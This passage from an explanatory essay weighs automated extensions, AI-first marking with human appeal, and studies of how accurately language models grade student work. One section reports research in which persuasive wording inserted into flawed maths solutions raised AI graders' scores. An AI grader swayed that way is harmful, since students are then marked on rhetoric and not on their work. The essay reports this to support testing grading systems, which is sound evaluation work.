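        and days + days_already_added <= 2
        and days <= days_left):
    deadline = deadline + days
    days_left = days_left - days
    result = "granted"
else:
    result = "sent to staff"
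```

The check that `days` is at least 1 prevents a request for minus three days from adding three days to someone's allowance.

A student with four days left in their extension allowance might ask on Thursday for two more days on a lab report due Friday. The request meets every condition, so the code moves the deadline to Sunday and leaves two days in the allowance. The student gets an answer within seconds.

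The student whose father has died asks for seven days and has none left. The request exceeds both the two-day limit and the student's remaining days, so the code sends the case to staff, and the model can attach a summary of what the student said. The code would do the same for a student who wanted a week's holiday, because the reason for a request doesn't affect the result.

The model can still misunderstand a request in this design, but asking the student to confirm the details should catch most of these mistakes. It would be worse if the model told the student "granted" when the code had returned "sent to staff", because the student would then rely on a deadline that doesn't exist. The code should therefore send its own message with the new date, as Flextensions does, and the course should tell students to rely on that message.

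### The University of Sydney's end dates

A programmer could easily change "sent to staff" to "refused", which would make the system much harsher. The University of Sydney ran something similar in 2016, although people rather than software applied the rules. Its special consideration process was for students whose work suffered because of short-term problems beyond their control. Course coordinators had considerable discretion over these cases until the university moved the decisions to a central office, without changing the underlying policy.

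Honi Soit, the university's student newspaper, reported that the office consistently refused applications without an end date, including those from students who couldn't say when a terminally ill parent would die or when a depressive episode or pregnancy would end. A student with cancer asked for more time after chemotherapy caused bone pain so severe that typing was impossible. The office refused the same day, calling the condition a "long-term issue", and the student deferred the following semester. Another student, whose parent had died, had to get a death certificate, which takes up to six weeks, and then received one extra day.

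It is unclear how common such cases were, because the newspaper relied largely on people with complaints and the university declined to release figures on refusals. One senior lecturer told Honi Soit that the new process had dramatically reduced academics' workload and worked well for standard requests. That could be true even if the process handled other requests badly. An end date is a quick way to check that a problem is short-term, and it presumably worked for flu.

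Having people make the decisions didn't prevent any of this. Someone whose job is to check a form against a rule may treat people no better than software would. The online form had only a few categories and listed no one to contact about complicated matters. Refusals came from a no-reply address, with little reasoning and no information about appeals.

Staff on CS 161, the course that produced Flextensions, had the same worry. Their 2022 post *Who Handles Extensions* says that instructors sometimes adopt blanket policies to reduce bias, but that staff then turn students away because of those policies. The post says this undermines disability accommodations and "standardizes 'unintentional' cruelty". It also warns against automating rejections, because a refusal can convince a struggling student that they don't belong on the course.

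But CS 161 strongly favours automatic extensions, so that staff can stop judging whether students deserve them and spend that time on the few in alarming situations. The course objects instead to refusing students by policy, which software may not do under the view in this section either. Rules can also accommodate disability. The University of Glasgow gives a higher allowance to students whose support plans include flexible deadlines.

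### Finding the hard cases

Defenders of published rules can reply that Sydney's hard cases should have gone to someone with discretion. The University of Sydney now works more like this, with central staff deciding standard applications and passing non-standard ones to the course's coordinator. Students who have a problem submitting work other than exams can also use a simple extension of up to five calendar days, according to the university. At UCD, a working group is writing example cases to help boards decide applications consistently.

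This makes the students in the worst trouble wait the longest. Automatic extension days can cover part of that wait. At the University of Glasgow, a student who has used an automatic extension can still claim extenuating circumstances for the same assignment if their situation gets worse. But the bereaved student in the example has no days left, so the course would need to keep some emergency days outside the allowance.

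The reply also assumes that someone will notice when a case is hard. The code above measures how much time a student requests, which is a poor measure of how much trouble they are in. Suppose the bereaved student had four days left and asked for two. The code would grant them at once, and no staff member would hear about the death. An instructor answering the same request might have offered condolences, a longer extension and the name of a counsellor.

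Software can count repeated extension requests, which are one sign that a student is struggling. *Supporting Mastery Learning with Flexible Extensions* (Tang, Yim and colleagues, 2024) examines a Berkeley data science course with 1,225 students, where staff invited students who kept asking for extensions to a 30-minute meeting. Students who requested more extension days tended to do worse on the final exam, with a correlation of −0.9. A correlation that strong probably describes averages for groups of students, although the paper doesn't specify. It also doesn't show that extensions lowered anyone's score, since struggling students would ask for more time anyway, but staff can still use repeated requests to find those students. The University of Glasgow may likewise offer a "supportive conversation" to a student who uses all three extensions within a short period.

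Finding these students doesn't guarantee that staff can help them. *Supporting Students at Scale* (Luo, Sheng and Yan, 2025) reports early findings from another large computing course, where support meetings gave students a way to talk to staff that the class had otherwise lacked. Students who used both meetings and extensions still submitted later and got lower grades. They may have had the most trouble to begin with, so the findings don't show that the meetings failed.

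Counting requests is also slow, because half the term may have passed by the third one. A language model could respond to the first message if the student mentions the funeral. The code would grant the two days, and the model would ask whether the student wants the instructor to know. The assistant would then be judging which messages suggest serious trouble, as well as applying a rule. Letting it make that judgement seems fairly safe, provided it can use it only to bring a person in.

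The assistant should ask the student before telling anyone, because some students choose the automatic extension to avoid explaining themselves. A course that doesn't ask for reasons has to accept that it will sometimes fail to notice a grieving student who writes only "can I have until Sunday?"

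## The view that AI should decide first, with appeal to a person

A third view is that the assistant should decide the cases that published rules leave to staff, and that its decision should stand unless the student appeals to a person. Under the published rules, a bereaved student with no extension days left has to wait until Monday for staff to consider the request. The assistant could grant or refuse the extra week on Friday night. It could also mark an essay within minutes.

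The closest public defenses of this view are about marking. Jack Graves, a law professor at Syracuse University, lets ChatGPT grade first. "AI doesn't get tired; it doesn't get distracted; it doesn't get frustrated," Graves says in ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*. Graves used to redo most of ChatGPT's grading and is now "very comfortable spot-checking". Graves can also imagine bots running tests that students must pass to continue with a course. Students could retake a test as often as they liked and file a protest if they thought the AI had treated them unfairly. Graves would never see the failed attempts, so a student the bot wrongly failed would have to protest or try again.

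Others propose a weaker version of this view. Sarpong (2026), in *AI no substitute for human judgement?*, would have AI calculate baseline scores while the academic becomes a "high-level editor and adjudicator" who reviews its comments. Sarpong admits that this might not save much time. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, asks its judges which of two pieces is better. In *What do you prefer*, the company recommends that AI make 90% of these judgements and teachers the other 10%, which still lets people see every piece twice.

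### Consistency, speed and reasons

The argument from consistency starts with how much human markers disagree. No More Marking's *AI assessments for KS3 English Literature* cites 2017 Ofqual research that found English literature candidates had only a 52% chance of getting their true grade, compared with 96% in maths. Sarpong adds that markers tire, so the fortieth script in a pile gets worse feedback than the fifth.

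Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who both work for No More Marking, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do. They also report that two people agree about 85% of the time on which piece of creative writing is better, and that an AI and a person agree 82–83% of the time. Most of the big disagreements came from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. Christodoulou still wants people to judge some of the work, because students should learn to write in ways that other people appreciate.

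Consistency has a drawback when the marker is wrong. A student with an unusual style might meet one unsympathetic examiner and several sympathetic ones over a degree. If every module uses the same model, and that model scores the style too low, the student loses marks every time.

The argument from speed is easier to defend. At Imperial College London, Robert Chatley used a language model to assess weekly coding exercises in a module with about 230 students, and returned feedback within three working days. An ordinary program uses the model's review to calculate the mark, which counts for a small part of the module. In *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026), Chatley says that where the model and earlier human markers differed widely, the model was usually right. But the system is Chatley's own, and the comparison doesn't show how accurately AI marks other kinds of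 work.

An AI can also give every student reasons for the mark on each criterion, which many human markers don't have time to write. These reasons may not describe how the model arrived at the mark, but a student can check them against the essay. If the AI writes that the third paragraph cites no evidence when it cites two studies, the student has a clear ground for appeal.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, tells ABA Journal that students expect a person to grade their exams and that it isn't fair to change that without their agreement. Telling them in advance would help, but they have little power to say no. Schwarcz therefore thinks professors should grade first and use AI to look for discrepancies.

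It is also unclear why a person should have the last word if human markers are so inconsistent. A reader raised a version of this objection under No More Marking's article, asking what a review would mean once a machine had done the marking. The best answer is probably that the person hearing an appeal has the student's argument about what went wrong, which the first marker lacked, and can answer for the result. Neither point makes the second mark more accurate when the student simply hopes for a higher one.

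In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking in high-stakes exams, given the right conditions and safeguards, but finds that current evidence doesn't support a general case for it.

### A course where AI marked the exams and answered the appeals

Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, describe a system that goes further than Graves does. They used it in one second-year object-oriented programming course at Gebze Technical University in Turkey in autumn 2024. The 102 students took nine quizzes, a midterm and a final.

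Students wrote their answers by hand in an exam hall, got back a scan, and typed them into an online form. A language model compared the two versions to catch anyone who had improved an answer while typing it. A model then graded each answer using the question, a rubric and a list of common mistakes with their penalties. A model also wrote the paper's example rubric.

Students who disagreed with a grade could object through another form. A language model received the objection along with the question, the rubric, the student's answer and the first evaluation, and wrote a reply. Aytutuldu and colleagues mention a systematic review of the appeals but don't describe a member of staff deciding any of them.

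Students submitted 185 appeals on about 850 papers, and 137 of the appeals (74%) changed the grade. The averages below use a 0–100 scale and include failed appeals.

| Exam | Average before appeal | Average after appeal | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quizzes | 18.7 | 33.6 | 14.8 |
| Midterm | 28.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 |
| Final | 31.2 | 38.7 | 7.5 |
| All 185 appeals | 21.6 | 34.4 | 12.8 |

Successful appeals raised grades by an average of about 17 points. Aytutuldu and colleagues think quiz grades changed most because a quiz usually had a single question, so one misjudged answer could ruin the grade.

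The paper reports no independent check of the new grades, so we can't tell from the 74% how often the first marker was wrong or whether the appeals worked. The first grades may have been badly wrong. Students complained, for example, of getting zero for partly right answers. But the model may instead have granted appeals regardless of their merit. The researchers could have tested this by asking experienced markers to grade the appealed papers without seeing either grade, or by submitting some deliberately bad appeals to see how many succeeded.

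The study also can't show how many errors remained in the papers that nobody appealed, and it doesn't give the number of different students who appealed. Because there were 11 exams, the 185 appeals could have come from most of the class or from a couple of dozen students who appealed repeatedly.

The paper's evidence on consistency is mixed. Two people separately marked 30 students' answers to the same 15-mark final-exam question. One gave an average of 6.8 on the first pass and the other gave 9.0. The models also differed across all 73 final exams, with GPT-4o giving an average of 36 and Gemini 44, although they ranked the students in nearly the same order. With a pass mark of 40, the choice of model could decide whether a typical student passed. The paper contradicts itself on whether the models or the people were more consistent when they marked the same work twice.

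Of the 49 students who answered a survey at the end, 22 found the feedback helpful, but 43 opposed using the system again. None expressed confidence in its fairness. Since a model also handled the appeals, it's hard to know whether the students would have felt differently if a person had handled them.

### Appeals to people in Texas

Texas comes closer to the arrangement this view recommends, although it uses an older kind of AI. Since December 2023, a scoring engine trained on human-scored essays has given the first score to written answers in STAAR, the state's standardized school tests. The Texas Education Agency sends at least 25% of the answers to human scorers. These include answers where the engine has low confidence, according to The Austin Chronicle. A parent or school district can then ask for a rescore, which a person always carries out.

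Part of the motive was a shortage of money for markers. A redesign of the tests greatly increased the number of written answers, and having only people mark them would have cost up to $20 million more a year.

*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reported that schools requested 64,489 rescores of reading answers in spring 2026, up from 2,758 two years earlier. About one request in five led to a higher score. Computers had given 58% of the scores that went up, and people the rest.

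Computers score roughly three-quarters of written answers, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), so their 58% share of the corrections means human scores were over-represented. But people score the harder answers, and districts choose which tests to send back, so the figures don't show whether people or computers are more accurate.

Scores raised on review may not be evidence of many errors. In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against a group of districts that had sued over the tests. Its chief justice wrote that a rescore shows whether the computer and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". Texas never lowers a score on review, so two equally good markers who disagree at random will regularly produce higher scores.

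The reviews do matter to individual students. At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing English to passing after a review, but they believed they had failed until weeks after the school year ended. An instant first decision saves little time for a student who has to appeal it.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Suppose an AI marks 200 essays and gets 20 of them wrong. Ten of the wrong marks are too low, and four of the students who received those low marks appeal. A person then sees four of the 20 errors. Six students keep a mark that is too low, and ten keep one that is too high.

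Better appeal forms can't fix most of this. Even if all ten students whose marks were too low appealed, half the errors would still stand, because students rarely complain about a generous mark. The real proportion could be worse. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that AI tools typically give higher marks than people do. If 15 of the 20 wrong marks were too high, only two would reach a person.

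The person hearing appeals would also hear from students whose marks were right. If 10% of those 180 students appealed, the reviewer would get 18 unfounded appeals along with the four valid ones. A reviewer who has just rejected several weak cases might not read the next one carefully.

The 40% is a guess, and nobody seems to know the true figure for any system. Overall appeal rates vary widely. The Turkish course had about 22 appeals per 100 papers. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* reports that schools in England requested reviews for 4.2% of AS and A-level component entries in summer 2025. In Texas, the figure for reading tests in 2025 was below 1%.

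### Who appeals

Some students with bad marks are more likely to appeal than others. Li and Zafar (2023), in *Gender Differences in Regrades in College*, used records from a large American public university and found that men were 18.6% more likely than women to have an instructor change a grade in their favour. Surveys suggested that men asked more often, and in an experiment they were willing to pay more for the chance to ask. Differences in beliefs and personality explained almost a third of the gap.

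Cost can also affect who appeals. Texas charges $50 for a rescore if the score doesn't change. The Dallas district risked that fee on 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% came back with higher scores. One of its principals, whose students mostly come from low-income families, thought their parents would be unlikely to pay the $50 themselves. In England, a survey described in Tes' *Revealed* (2025) suggests that private schools rarely pay for reviews of exam marks themselves, and that state schools in the poorest areas are six times as likely to do so.

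Scott's *Independent schools challenge twice as many exam results than state schools* reports an older Ofqual analysis, which found that independent schools challenged one A-level result in eight and state schools one in 13. Independent schools' challenges were no more likely to succeed. If the success rates were about equal, independent schools won roughly 1.6 times as many changes per exam taken. State schools probably missed many challenges they could have won.

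The 40% in the example could hide the same inequality. If five of the ten students with low marks are confident and appeal 60% of the time, while the other five are hesitant and appeal 20% of the time, there are still four appeals, three of them from the confident students.

A course can make appeals free and quick. Students can also use AI to write them, which should help those who struggle to put a complaint into words but would increase the number of polished appeals without merit. An advice article in Times Higher Education warns that junior academics may find AI-generated appeals particularly challenging.

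### Checking work without waiting for an appeal

Defenders of the view have a good reply to much of this. A department can have a person re-mark a random sample of the work, whether or not anyone complains. Re-marking 20 of the 200 essays should reveal about two of the 20 errors, and these are as likely to affect a shy student as a confident one. It also catches marks that are too high.

Two corrections won't help the other students much, unless the errors have a common cause. If both essays lost marks for the same unusual but valid argument, staff can look for it in the remaining 180. Texas has a stronger version of this policy. The state agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses the process, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer if the engine doesn't match human scoring closely enough. David DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas, worries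 that "people stop checking" over time.

A routine check can reach students who never appealed. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that a yearly review had given about 27,200 students more credit, in some cases for answers such as "ferst" where the key had "first". The engine hadn't scored any of those answers, so the review supports routine checking in general but provides little evidence of how often it catches an AI's mistakes.

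A department that finds a mark was too generous has to decide whether to lower it. Taking marks from a student who did nothing wrong seems harsh, and Texas doesn't do it. But where an instructor grades on a curve, one student's undeserved marks can lower another student's grade. Re-marking before releasing any grades would avoid much of the problem, but students would wait longer for their grades.

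Extensions need a different arrangement, because an appeal often comes too late to repair a refusal. If the assistant wrongly refuses the bereaved student on Friday night, the student must still wait until Monday for a person, and worries about the refusal in the meantime. Wrongly giving someone else an extra week usually does little harm. A course could therefore let the assistant grant extensions but never refuse them, and have it send doubtful cases to staff. Staff would still have to review a sample of the extensions it granted, because no student will appeal one.

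## How accurately AI marks student work

Suppose a lecturer gives three essays 58, 64 and 72 out of 100, and an AI gives them 61, 64 and 69. The AI is three marks above the lecturer on the first essay and three below on the last, so its *mean error* is two marks, though on average its marks are neither lenient nor harsh. Its *exact agreement* is one essay in three. UK universities call 70 and above a First, the 60s an upper second (2:1) and the 50s a lower second (2:2), so the AI also matches the lecturer's degree class on only one essay, moving one student up a class and another down.

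Mean error can also make a poor marker look good. If most essays in a course deserve something near 63, an AI that gives every essay 63 will have a low mean error. Researchers therefore often report *quadratic weighted kappa* as well. It is 1 when two markers always agree and around 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

All these measures treat the human mark as correct, but human markers disagree with each other. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of a psychology degree in which the correlation between two markers' scores ranged from 0.47 on one compulsory unit to 0.93 on another. The gap between an AI's mark and a lecturer's should therefore be compared with the gap between two people who marked the same work independently. An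 AI that differs from a lecturer by five marks is doing well if a second lecturer would differ by eight, but not if the second lecturer would differ by only two.

### Psychology essays at three universities

OpRaise, a research project led from Cambridge, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for their degrees. In May 2026, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* reported that AI matched the human markers' degree class 35% to 65% of the time. Corsi and colleagues published the full analysis in October. The table shows their results for a weighted average of the three models' marks, on essays they had not used to choose the prompts.

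| University | Essays | Same degree class | Mean error | Mean error if every essay got the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 63% | 5.2 | about 7 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 53% | 5.2 | about 5.5 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 35% | 8.3 | about 9 |

The last column is an estimate based on the spread of the human marks, and assumes that they follow a bell curve. If the estimate is roughly right, the models at two of the universities had only slightly smaller errors than someone who gave every student the same mark. At Manchester Metropolitan, 36% of the essays fell in the 60s, so a marker who gave every essay a 2:1 would have matched the human class about as often as the models did. The models were better than this at ranking the essays, but only moderately.

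The AI systems were least accurate on the best and weakest essays. Essays that people had marked below 50 got nearly 12 marks too many on average, and those that people had given Firsts got nearly 12 too few.

A second human marker would produce some of this pattern too. An essay marked 75 probably had a slightly generous marker, so another person would tend to give it a little less. But this effect is too small to explain the models' marks. When two essays' human marks differed by 10, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. A second human's marks would differ by an average of 10 times the correlation between the two markers, if both spread their marks equally. That is at least 4.7, based on the lowest correlation in the 1997 study's range.

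Corsi and colleagues tried several remedies:

- *Prompts.* They tested 27 versions of the marking prompt. Warning the models against bunching their marks in the middle didn't make any of them more accurate. Neither did giving them the full rubric, which increased Gemini's mean error by 1.3 marks.
- *Adjusting the marks afterwards.* Adding 3.9 marks to all of Claude's scores reduced its mean error from 7.4 to 6.7. Stretching the marks to restore their spread improved kappa but made the average error worse.
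- *Combining models.* The average of the three was no more reliable than the best single model. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, against the 19% one would expect if their errors were independent.

The shared errors suggest that one model is a poor check on another. However, each essay had only one human mark, and that mark may sometimes have been wrong. If three models all noticed a strength that the lecturer missed, the study would count this as a shared error.

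The models' stated confidence in each mark was also uninformative. An assistant that escalates when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold would need a better estimate.

### Length, vocabulary and local differences

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* says that all the systems, "unlike human examiners", gave higher marks for length, range of vocabulary and complex sentences. The October analysis partly contradicts this. A measure combining length with density of information was the strongest predictor of both human and AI marks, and both also tended to be higher for essays with a rich vocabulary.

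Sentence complexity was the clearest difference, because it predicted the AI marks but not the human ones. Surface features in general, together with the student's university, accounted for 39% of the variation in the combined AI marks and 11% in the human marks. This gives some reason to worry about students who write good arguments in plain sentences, including many who are writing in a second language, although a correlation doesn't show that adding subordinate clauses would raise a mark.

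It is unclear why the models did so much better on Cambridge essays. Differences in the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the gap in mean error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, and the models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan even on essays of the same class. In May the university had suspected that the cause was the range of grades, which it described as narrowest at Cambridge. A department can't assume that another university's results will hold for its own students.

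The study can't directly show whether the models marked worse than another lecturer would, because it had no second human mark. When ranking essays, the models performed within the range of past human markers at Cambridge, and near or below the bottom of that range at the other two universities. Researchers have since tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 on exams, but not on these essays.

### Two computer science exams

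AI does much better in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), which used a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. The exam consisted of programming questions worth 35 marks. Two people had graded every submission independently. The models received a reference solution, a rubric and grading guidelines, and marked the code without running it.

The most accurate of 171 combinations of model and prompt used Gemini 3 Flash and had a mean error of 1.64 marks. The two human graders differed by 2.61 marks on average. That gap ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks across pairs of graders, so some students' results depended heavily on who graded them.

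The comparison favours the AI, because its reference mark was the average of the two graders. Averaging cancels some of each grader's error, so the average is an easier target than either person's mark. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each grader's mark equals the deserved mark plus an independent error of typical size *s*:

- The gap between two graders contains both errors, so its typical size is √2 × *s*, or 1.41*s*. On this exam, that was 2.61 marks.
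- A third, equally good grader would typically differ from the average of the first two by √1.5 × *s*, or 1.22*s*. That comes to about 2.26 marks.
- Even a perfect marker would differ from the average by √0.5 × *s*, or 0.71*s*, which is about 1.3 marks.

The AI's 1.64 is still better than the fairer figure of 2.26, and is close to what a perfect marker would get. Habibullah and colleagues checked this more directly by comparing the AI with each grader separately. On average, the AI disagreed with a grader by 0.54 marks less than the graders disagreed with each other. They note that this makes the AI more consistent than a human grader, but not necessarily more correct. If both graders made the same kind of mistake, an AI that made it too would still score well on this comparison.

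Newer models weren't always better than human graders. GPT-5.5 was about as good as a human grader, with a mean error of 2.43, while Claude Opus 5 was worse, at 3.54. GPT-5.4, one of the models in the psychology study, had an error of 4.69, so a new version can be much more accurate than the last. On a second exam, in machine learning, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had errors smaller than the gap between the human graders.

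### School exams

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) avoids the problem with averages by measuring the AI's agreement with each of two examiners and then taking the mean. Its dataset contains 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. About 15% of the answers include handwriting.

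In every subject, the best model agreed with the examiners at least as well as the two examiners agreed with each other. In English, GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.75, against 0.65 between the examiners. In maths, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.86 against 0.84, and in the sciences Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.74 against 0.69. The models received a one-line instruction, the question and the mark scheme, and did little or no reasoning before answering.

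Fox, Samra and Jung all work for Medly AI, and the answers came from the company's own mock exams. The English result is also based on only eight questions. Still, it suggests that AI can mark essays at least to some extent.

Several differences could explain why the models did so much better on English than on psychology. A GCSE mark scheme describes each level of performance, and the English dataset covers the full range of attainment, which makes it easier for any two markers to agree on who did better. The models tested on English were also mostly newer. The English examiners agreed with each other rather poorly, so the models had a low standard to match. The standard for psychology might also have been low if those essays had had two human marks.

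### A "strict grader" instruction

Habibullah and colleagues also tested what happens when an instructor edits the prompt. They normally instructed the model to act as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. In the alternative prompt, they instructed it to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and never to give partial credit for tasks that don't run correctly. An instructor worried about grade inflation could easily write something like this.

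The harsh grading prompt pushed 14 of the 17 open models (models that anyone can download and run) out of the usable range on the computer vision exam. The researchers set the limit of that range at a mean error of 8 marks out of 35, about three times the gap between human graders. Three models gave almost every student zero. The word "harsh" had little effect by itself, and most of the damage came from the two sentences about withholding credit. Larger models weren't consistently safer.

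In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions marked zero had written explanations awarding partial credit. A student would have strong grounds to appeal such a mark, but only if they could see the explanation.

The commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all stayed within the usable range on this exam, but that range is generous. It includes GPT-5.5 even though its mean error rose from 2.43 to 4.43, making it clearly worse than a human grader when it had been about as good.

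On the machine learning exam, the same instruction made ten of the open models worse and seven better. Those seven had been marking too generously, and the instruction offset some of that by making them harsher. An instructor who tried it only on that exam might conclude that it works, then use it on another exam where it makes models fail students who had earned most of the marks.

Fine-tuning largely fixed the problem. The researchers trained five small open models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from the two exams and tested them on other students' answers. On the computer vision exam, the models' mean errors fell to between 1.75 and 2.01, while the human graders of those students differed by 2.83. After this training, harsh instructions changed the error by at most about a third of a mark.

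A department would need hundreds of graded submissions to fine-tune a model this way, probably including some from each new exam. Models fine-tuned on only one of the exams also improved on the other, but their average error there was still larger than the difference between human graders' marks. A lecturer who sets new questions each year therefore can't rely on a model fine-tuned on last year's exam.

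### Proofs

How to mark a mathematical proof depends on what the course lets students leave out. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, mark 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a university course on economics and computing. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant marked the same answers.

The two assistants, one graduate and one undergraduate, chose the same rubric item for solution quality 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistant 67% of the time and with the undergraduate 63%. On the final part, which built on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed on 93% of answers, but the model agreed with each of them on only 33%.

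The model was often correct when it flagged an error. When the two human markers disagreed, often one of them had missed an error, which the model tended to catch but deduct more marks for. It also deducted marks for skipping steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's.

Newer models are much better at mathematics, but they may still make these mistakes, as an excellent mathematician from another university could if nobody had explained the course's conventions. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest writing these conventions down where staff can edit them, but they haven't tested whether this helps. The GCSE maths results involve newer models but not university proofs, so they don't settle whether the problem remains.

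### Whether AI marks are too high

A 2026 study by Smith, Shore and Francis, reported in Times Higher Education, found that AI tends to mark more generously than people. They had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria, using four prompts. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) presents the study as showing that AI cannot replace human markers, but 50 essays and one company's product are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

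The other studies don't show that AI is generous in general. In psychology, all three models marked below the human average, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks depending on the model and university. The proof marker was too harsh. In the computer science exams, many models were harsh on one paper and lenient on the other. To find out which students its AI will favour, a department has to compare the AI's marks with human marks on its own assignments.

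### Persuasive wording in submitted work

A student can also try to influence the marker through the work itself. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive language to maths solutions that contained deliberate mistakes, without changing the mathematics. They then asked 14 models to score the solutions from 0 to 5.

The added wording raised scores by up to 8% on average. In the largest case, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rose from 3.88 to 4.19, which would be about six marks on a 100-mark scale and enough to change a degree class. The effect was usually smaller, and some attempts lowered the score. GPT-4o was affected least, but its scores still rose by as much as 4.2%. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, and prompts designed to counter the persuasion only partly reduced it.

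All these models are now old, and none of the newer ones in the exam and psychology studies faced the same test. Hwang and colleagues also used solutions written by GPT-4o, so the size of the effect on real coursework is uncertain. A student who can talk to the assistant has more chances to persuade it, because they can respond to its objections. A department should at least test its marking system on altered copies of old submissions before relying on it.

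### What this means for different kinds of work

A language model is usually unnecessary to mark quizzes, numerical problems and very short answers with a fixed solution. Queen Mary University of London's *AI for marking what it can and cannot do in university assessment* recommends keeping traditional automated marking for these, because it follows fixed rules and is predictable.

The same goes for an arithmetical slip, such as the gradebook total of 68 that should be 78, because correcting it doesn't require judging the quality of the work. But the software should check for other explanations before anyone changes the grade, since the ten missing marks could be a late penalty that the instructor applied correctly.

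AI can reasonably draft marks for code and exam answers if it has a detailed mark scheme and the department has tested the exact model and prompt on the exam. On this kind of work, the best systems already agree with human markers about as well as a second marker would. If staff change the prompt, they should check its marks against human marks before using it, as they would for a new marker.

With proofs, the model can point out possible errors, and someone who knows the course can decide how much each one matters.

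University essays are harder to mark accurately. In the psychology study, the combined models' average error was between five and eight marks. If a student with 58 argues that the essay deserved 65, that error is about as large as the difference in dispute, so the models' marks would be weak evidence of who was right. An assistant shouldn't settle that appeal, however well the student argues.

OpRaise suggests that AI could instead mark essays alongside a person, with large differences leading to a review. That seems sensible, but reviewing every difference of ten marks or more would work badly with these models. At Manchester Metropolitan, they gave Firsts nearly 14 marks too few on average, so this rule would flag most of them. A department could compare each AI mark with the mark the AI usually gives to essays with the same human mark, and ask a second person to read those where the gap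 is large.

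## Whether teachers catch AI mistakes

Each of the three views relies on a person to notice mistakes, whether that person is approving a draft mark, judging a case the rules don't fit, or hearing an appeal. This doesn't protect students much if the person usually agrees with the AI.

### An experiment with a deliberately wrong mark

Dickinson's doubts about an academic's signature were based partly on an experiment in Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 schoolteachers one student exercise with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10.

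The exercise had five answers, and a list told the teacher which were right. The researchers varied two things at random:

- *The error.* For some teachers, four of the five answers were right, so the work deserved 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the work deserved 2 and the 5 was too generous.
- *The label.* Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an algorithmic grading system had.

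Each teacher then chose a mark, and the researchers measured the gap between it and the fair mark. The gap was 3 points if the teacher left the 5 alone and 0 if the teacher fully corrected it.

| Error in the mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
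| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label. This is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the 1.39-point gap under the colleague label. Before the researchers adjusted for factors such as the teachers' subject, county and experience, the difference was only 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no measurable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

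The label seems to be the smaller part of the problem. Even with the list of right answers in front of them, teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh 5 ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, nearly half the original error. Teachers did worse on generous marks under either label.

Some of this is presumably *anchoring*, where seeing a number first pulls a person's own judgment towards it. But no group marked the exercise without seeing the 5, so the experiment can't show how much anchoring contributed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, did include a group that saw no AI suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than that group. Tutors who saw the AI's answer without an explanation were wrong in 66% of these cases, and lay people in 76%.

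### Why teachers accepted harsh marks

After choosing a mark, the Greek teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and on how well they understood the reasons for the mark. In the harsh case, the ability ratings statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and the responsibility ratings for about 47%. These shares overlap because the researchers analysed each rating separately. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers treat strictness as a sign of competence, so they don't give a generous AI the same credit and correct it more readily than they otherwise would.

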